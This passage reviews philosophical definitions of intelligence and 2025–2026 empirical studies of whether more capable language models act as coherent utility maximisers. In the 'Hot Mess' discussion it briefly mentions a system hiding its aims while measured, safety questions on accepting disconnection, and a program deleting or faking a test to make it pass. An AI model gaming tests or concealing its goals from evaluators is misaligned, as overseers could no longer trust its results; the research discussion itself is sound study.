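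Stored behaviour is much harder to adapt. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best routes to a big cheese via a small blue cheese on one side and via a small pink one on the other. If the rat now wants all three cheeses, averaging the two routes may take it straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. It needs to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

### A machine with every answer

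*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could pass the Turing test without planning, by looking up stored conversations. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Before the test, a huge team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each new message, it finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line, until the hour is up.

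Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly on both boards, but his games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He rules out only certain ways of producing it, such as looking up a ready-made answer. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms.

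We could replace the third slot-machine player with a table like this. For each round, the table needs an entry for every possible record of which earlier rounds paid. That means 1 entry for the first round, 2 for the second, and so on up to 512 for the tenth, or 1,023 in all. The table would press the same buttons as the player and have the same universal intelligence. A table for 100 rounds would need about 10³⁰ entries, and one for 300 rounds would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

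Conversation would take far more storage. Block considers the objection that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the machine must store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. It could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but if the judge types half the sentences, the machine would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to converse sensibly", then an unintelligent machine that conversed sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Yet we can describe such a machine without contradiction, even if nobody could build one.

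Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities. One could therefore define intelligence as conversing sensibly without an astronomically large search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition now refers to what happens inside the machine. He seems right, but the size of the table still matters when we judge real machines. No such table would fit in the universe, so a machine that can answer whatever the judge says must produce its answers in some other way. Good conversation can therefore be strong evidence of intelligence, even if intelligence consists of something else.

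Others dispute Block's conclusion itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This argument may hold for a machine that only types, but Block also describes a robot with a table for everything a person could see or do, and its behaviour would not differ from a person's. Legg and Hutter accept that a big enough table would be intelligent, because they want machines that work and don't care whether they use a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. That is reasonable for someone who only wants a working machine, but to explain why the machine gives good answers, we would have to look to its programmers.

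### Selection without foresight

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains without a programmer. Suppose one bird in 10,000 inherits a slightly better setting for the switch that sends it to the risky feeding place, and birds with this setting leave 1% more offspring. If we ignore chance, the ratio of these birds to the others grows by 1% each generation, so they make up half the population after about 925 generations. Many such changes can bring the switch close to the best possible setting, although nothing in the process compares settings.

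Selection has the same limitation as Alchian's short-sighted grasshopper, which couldn't go down in order to climb higher later. In giraffes, a nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down the neck into the chest, loops round an artery near the heart, and goes back up the neck. In the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, which had no neck, this route was direct. As the neck grew longer, the nerve gradually lengthened with it, and no small change could move it to the other side of the artery.

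Legg and Hutter count the ability to learn and adapt quickly as essential to intelligence. They note that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work without requiring much intelligence. There would be a strong case for calling natural selection intelligent if intelligence only meant finding good solutions to many kinds of problem, but most of its trials fail and it is extremely slow by Legg and Hutter's standard.

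The organisms that natural selection produces need not pursue what it favours. Some plankton, for example, would follow an artificial light. People understand far more than plankton do about survival and reproduction, yet many use contraception.

Silver and colleagues allow for this difference. They suggest that selection for reproductive success explains the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an inner reward, such as the taste of food or the absence of pain, explains how that brain develops. A child who learns where the biscuits are is pursuing their sweet taste. Selection explains why she likes that taste, but we would predict her behaviour badly if we assumed that she was trying to maximise her reproductive success.

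Glukhov goes further and denies that reproduction is the objective of evolution. Many genetic changes make no difference to survival or reproduction, and spread or disappear by chance. This is a sound reason not to explain every feature of an organism by maximising. He also argues that apes and humans became less successful at reproducing when they switched from litters to single births. This argument is weaker, because a mother who raises two single babies leaves more descendants than one who loses all but one of a litter of eight.

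### Learning from very little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A skill can come from the system's designers or from enormous amounts of practice, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. Leaving out some details, his measure is

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

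Generalising is harder the more a task differs from anything the system has been prepared for. Suppose two programs start with equally little built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. The first gets about a hundred times the score of the second for that task.

This measure explains why Block's machine seems so stupid. Its programmers anticipated everything the judge could say, so it never has to generalise and scores zero. Deep Blue scores very low because its engineers supplied most of what it knew about chess, and natural selection does badly because it needs a huge number of trials. By this measure, a child can also be more intelligent than an adult who can do far more, if the child learns faster. Universal intelligence gives some credit for fast learning too, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. But it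 gives the same credit for whatever the designers built in, as when the specialist scored a perfect 1.0 on the irregular list.

To apply Chollet's definition, we need to know fully where a skill came from. Chollet published a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. A person usually sees these puzzles for the first time in the test. If a program's developers have trained it on a million similar puzzles, the same score is much weaker evidence of intelligence. It is also unclear how much of what people inherit through evolution should count as built-in knowledge. Chollet suggests comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects and numbers.

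More recent proposals disagree about whether to measure learning, performance or something else. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and tested for it in ten areas taken from research on human abilities. They found that the models of the time had extensive knowledge but could hardly store new long-term memories. Their definition is based on what a system can do now, so unlike Chollet's it doesn't penalise a system for needing a lot of training.

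Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six older definitions, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, and prefers the view that intelligence is the ability to predict. But this view doesn't explain how predictions relate to behaviour, so Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. A woman who foresees every storm but always leaves her windows open has the first ability, but whether she has the second depends on what counts as a benefit to her. If she leaves the windows open to water her plants, she may be using her forecasts well.

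## Do more capable AI systems behave more like maximisers?

If intelligence were the ability to maximise, AI systems should behave more like maximisers as they become more capable. Researchers can test this by putting the same questions to the many language models that companies have released, from weak to very strong. The budget tests described earlier covered only a few models and narrow tasks. Since 2025 researchers have run broader tests of what models choose, how hard they work and how they fail.

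### Ranking five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies a little from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

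P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the same function as in the bird's chance of survival. If the parrot has a mean of 2 and property rights a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would make a quarter of triples circular, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had not used to fit them, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This is good evidence for the descriptive reading of "it maximises utility", and some evidence for the predictive one.

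The researchers then offered the models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, the gamble should have a utility of 0, the average of the two. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble tended to be closer to the average for its prizes, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For gambles of this kind, the correlation between the distance from the average and a model's score on a test of general knowledge was about −0.68.

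This test is harder to pass than it may seem, because the distances between the fitted utilities come from how often a model reverses its choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived such distances from gambles, and the two scales may not agree. But a model that gave every gamble a utility somewhere between those of its prizes would already have a fairly small gap, so a small gap doesn't prove that the model averages the prizes' utilities.

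Larger models also seemed to value some things as means to others. In 20 invented scenarios, two starting states could each lead to a good or a bad ending. The first state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the second a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, but not when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

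Finally, the models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. With ten paintings to choose from, random answers would do so 10% of the time, so the utilities clearly help predict answers to a new kind of question. But a model that always maximised them would score 100%, and the questions tested only what the models said they would do.

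### The missing middle option

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. For each country they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life.

That figure may partly reflect how little the number of lives affected GPT-4o's choices. If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). When d is 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 if a is 1, but about 10 if a is 0.1. So a slight leaning towards one country can produce an extreme exchange rate in a model that barely distinguishes between saving one life and saving ten.

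Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the apparent preference for some countries came from the way the question was asked. They asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

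The researchers' other experiments, on five leading models of the time, found similar instability. In a 180-question opinion survey, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering significantly changed their ratings on three of the six cultural traits tested.

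*Utility Engineering* partly answers this by pointing out that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright and still favour them across many forced choices. Developers may well have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and its "no preference" answers could be a result of that training. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they did not retest the ten-to-one figure. Still, a utility function fitted to the forced choices gives the wrong prediction when the model is allowed to decline to choose. The fit therefore supports the predictive reading only for questions similar in form to those forced choices.

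### Choosing work and then doing it

A model can say which outcome it prefers without having to act on that preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models begin the task they had chosen. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the strongest available earlier in 2026. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and in another, which of two professional tasks to work on.

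More capable models made circular choices between questions less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the probability of a circle. This extends the finding of *Utility Engineering* to newer models and to choices with consequences. But some weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second, which creates circles. Without those models, the correlation for questions weakened slightly to −0.60, though the rank correlation was no longer significant. For professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

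Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because a preference that depends on an option's position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair if the only question is whether a utility function fits. But to explain the trend, we need to know whether capable models have more settled preferences or have just stopped favouring option A.

The models also had some unexpected preferences. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, they tended to choose the shorter one more often for dull work, such as alphabetising words, than for inventing metaphors, even when the two kinds of task required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models. A company would have little apparent reason to train for this, since customers often want a model to do dull work.

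In medical cases, researchers can ask for a model's beliefs and its decisions separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate question, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose a false alarm has a harm of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. At a 30% chance of illness, the expected harm is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a maximiser would defer.

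The researchers inferred the costs that best explained the models' decisions. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, along with DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and found that the decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent. The models were poor at describing the costs their decisions implied and at adopting different costs when asked. So a utility function can describe a model's decisions better than the model can, which is one reason not to rely on what models say they value.

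A ranking can also contain no cycles while the amounts behind it conflict. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. A model that said this person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $250 for another should also have said that the second would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. Answers to the two kinds of question disagreed widely for flights, flats and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce them. This shows that the amounts a model gives can depend on which question it is asked, but not that the models' own preferences conflict, because they were judging somebody else's.

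### A preferred outcome as an incentive

People usually work harder for things they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The options were policies, or saving the lives of people from various countries and religions or of various animals. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, which strongly supports the predictive reading.

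The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The models were told that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Each model did the same task for an outcome it ranked high and for one it ranked low. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry was for. Excluding ties, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

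The models were capable of doing better. Entries written under instructions urging effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that urging, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. Entries written to benefit a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, so consequences can affect how well a model works. But among ordinary outcomes, the fitted rankings didn't predict how well the models worked.

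This is evidence against the broad causal reading, in which a single set of values drives everything a model does. Those values may still produce its choices between outcomes. A conscientious human translator might also prefer the fee to go to one charity rather than another, and translate equally well either way. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

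Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas to estimate an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that larger models represent utility internally, but, as with the signals in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, researchers would have to alter that activity to find out whether choices depend on it. They also retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias in new situations, but retraining can change much else in a network, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of that activity.

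### Consistent errors and random errors

Failures offer another kind of evidence, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part, called squared bias, and a random part, called variance. If the right answer is 10 and a system answers 12 four times, its average squared error is 4, all of it consistent. If it gives 8, 12, 8 and 12, the average squared error is still 4, but all of it is random because the average answer is correct. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the random part's share of the total error.

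They measured this share on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on repairs to real software, and on safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

In every setting, the random share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had a much higher random share than the shorter half, although about as many were correct. Another critic has pointed out that, for some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. The pattern could then come from the questions rather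 than the models.

But telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps long reasoning often results from a model's difficulties rather than causing them.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, the random share of their errors fell on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In an artificial task, networks learned to imitate a program that repeatedly moves towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks made smaller consistent and random errors, but the consistent errors shrank faster, so the random share grew. The researchers also cite a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, machines and organisations to be less coherent.

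### What a high random share means

The random share can rise while a system gets better at hitting its target, as these invented figures show:

| System | Consistent part | Random part | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Stronger | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 80% |

The stronger system makes one twentieth as much error, with less of both kinds. Most of its remaining error is random, but that is no reason to conclude that it has stopped pursuing its goal. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection with a similar example. It adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A low random share therefore doesn't show that a system has a goal.

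The essay also objects to the emphasis on cases where larger models were less coherent. It argues that in most of the experiments, the random share stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The small networks in the artificial task made consistent errors because they couldn't do the task, so their errors are little evidence of what a highly capable system would aim for. The data don't support a general rule that larger models fail either more or less randomly.

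A commenter on the essay added that the best policy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors makes each move a third of the time, and this skill would look like noise under a measure based on one fixed move. The objection applies to predictions about systems that compete or explore, but not to the multiple-choice results, since each question has one right answer.

Another commenter defended the approach, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal would usually have no reason to vary its actions, so mostly random failures are some evidence against such a goal. The essay's author replied that a system hiding its aims could look friendly and erratic while anyone was measuring it. Both points seem right, so random failures are weak evidence against a wrong goal.

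One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the claims about future AI had gone too far. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. This measure compares separate attempts at a task, so it can miss the persistent pursuit of a goal within a single attempt. For example, a program told to make its software pass a test might sometimes delete the test and sometimes fake the result. These failures differ, but each may involve fifty well-chosen steps towards a definite goal.

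### Using all of one's abilities

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. The formal measures of goal-directedness described earlier don't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

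One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose that when measuring is its only task, a model measures well enough to build a tower of 17 centimetres. If its towers average 16 on the full task, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measured less well, and could manage only 16, would score 1 for the same tower.

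The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and on harder ones that involved planning and building two towers of equal height. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once.

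The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to measure something more general than skill with a particular tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its performance, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

A defender of maximisation could say that the models were weighing the height of the tower against the effort of measuring, like the piano seller who stops waiting for better offers. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measured only the models' pursuit of the stated goal, and that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. Supporting this defence would require estimating from one task how much weight a model gives to the effort of measuring, then using that estimate to predict when it stops measuring in another. Without that test, the weight could be chosen to make the behaviour look optimal.

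### How far the evidence reaches

The studies concern different readings of "it maximises utility", and some of them tested models that are now well behind the best:

| Study | Some of the models tested | Reading it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o | Descriptive and predictive, with a hint of the causal |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Predictive: forecasts fail when the format changes |
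| Wang and colleagues | GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Descriptive |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | Descriptive and predictive |
| Ford and colleagues | Six models | Descriptive, for judgements about other people |
| Zhou and Ackerman | GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 | Predictive for choices; against a broad causal reading |
| Hägele and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | Predictive: whether one failure resembles the next |
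| Everitt and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Predictive: whether the stated goal forecasts effort |

Researchers have replicated the finding that more capable models choose more consistently, using models released as late as 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests with gambles or free-form answers, or the measurements of random error, on models that recent. None of the studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

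The causal reading has the least evidence. The maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues come closer than most to testing it, because they compare a model's moves with its internal map. The model did about equally well when the researchers altered a maze without making it harder, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the look of particular mazes. As it reasoned, its internal activity came to carry less information about the layout and more about the next move. But the researchers tested only one model and gave it its target, so the experiments can't show whether models pursue values of their own.

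There also seems to be no published repeat of the block-building tests on newer systems. Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering, but had to exclude them because they kept making up measurement results. Such models are now standard, but it is unknown whether they would measure each block more than once.
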